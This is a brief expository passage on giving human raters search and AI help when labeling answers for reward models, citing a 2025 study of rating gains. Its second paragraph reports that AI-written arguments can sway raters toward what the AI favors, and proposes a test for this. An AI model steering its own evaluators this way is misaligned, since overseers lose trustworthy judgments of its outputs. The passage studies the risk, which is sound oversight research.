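Some evidence suggests that help of this kind improves ratings. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) had raters label pairs of answers under three conditions and used the labels to improve a reward model. Labels from raters who could use search engines and advanced AI models raised the model's score by 3.2 points. Giving raters only guidelines and AI-written notes about each task raised it by 1.1 points, and giving them just the conversation and the two answers helped less. The tools supplied facts as well as a reason to spend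 longer, so this result is stronger evidence for aided reflection than for extra time.

AI help can also steer the verdict. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that AI-written arguments sway people's ratings of how plausible an answer is. A rater who reflects with an AI's help may therefore end up approving what the AI already favored. Developers could test for this by giving one group of raters the AI's best arguments for one answer and another group its best arguments for the other. If the groups still disagree after long reflection, their verdicts depend on which arguments they read.
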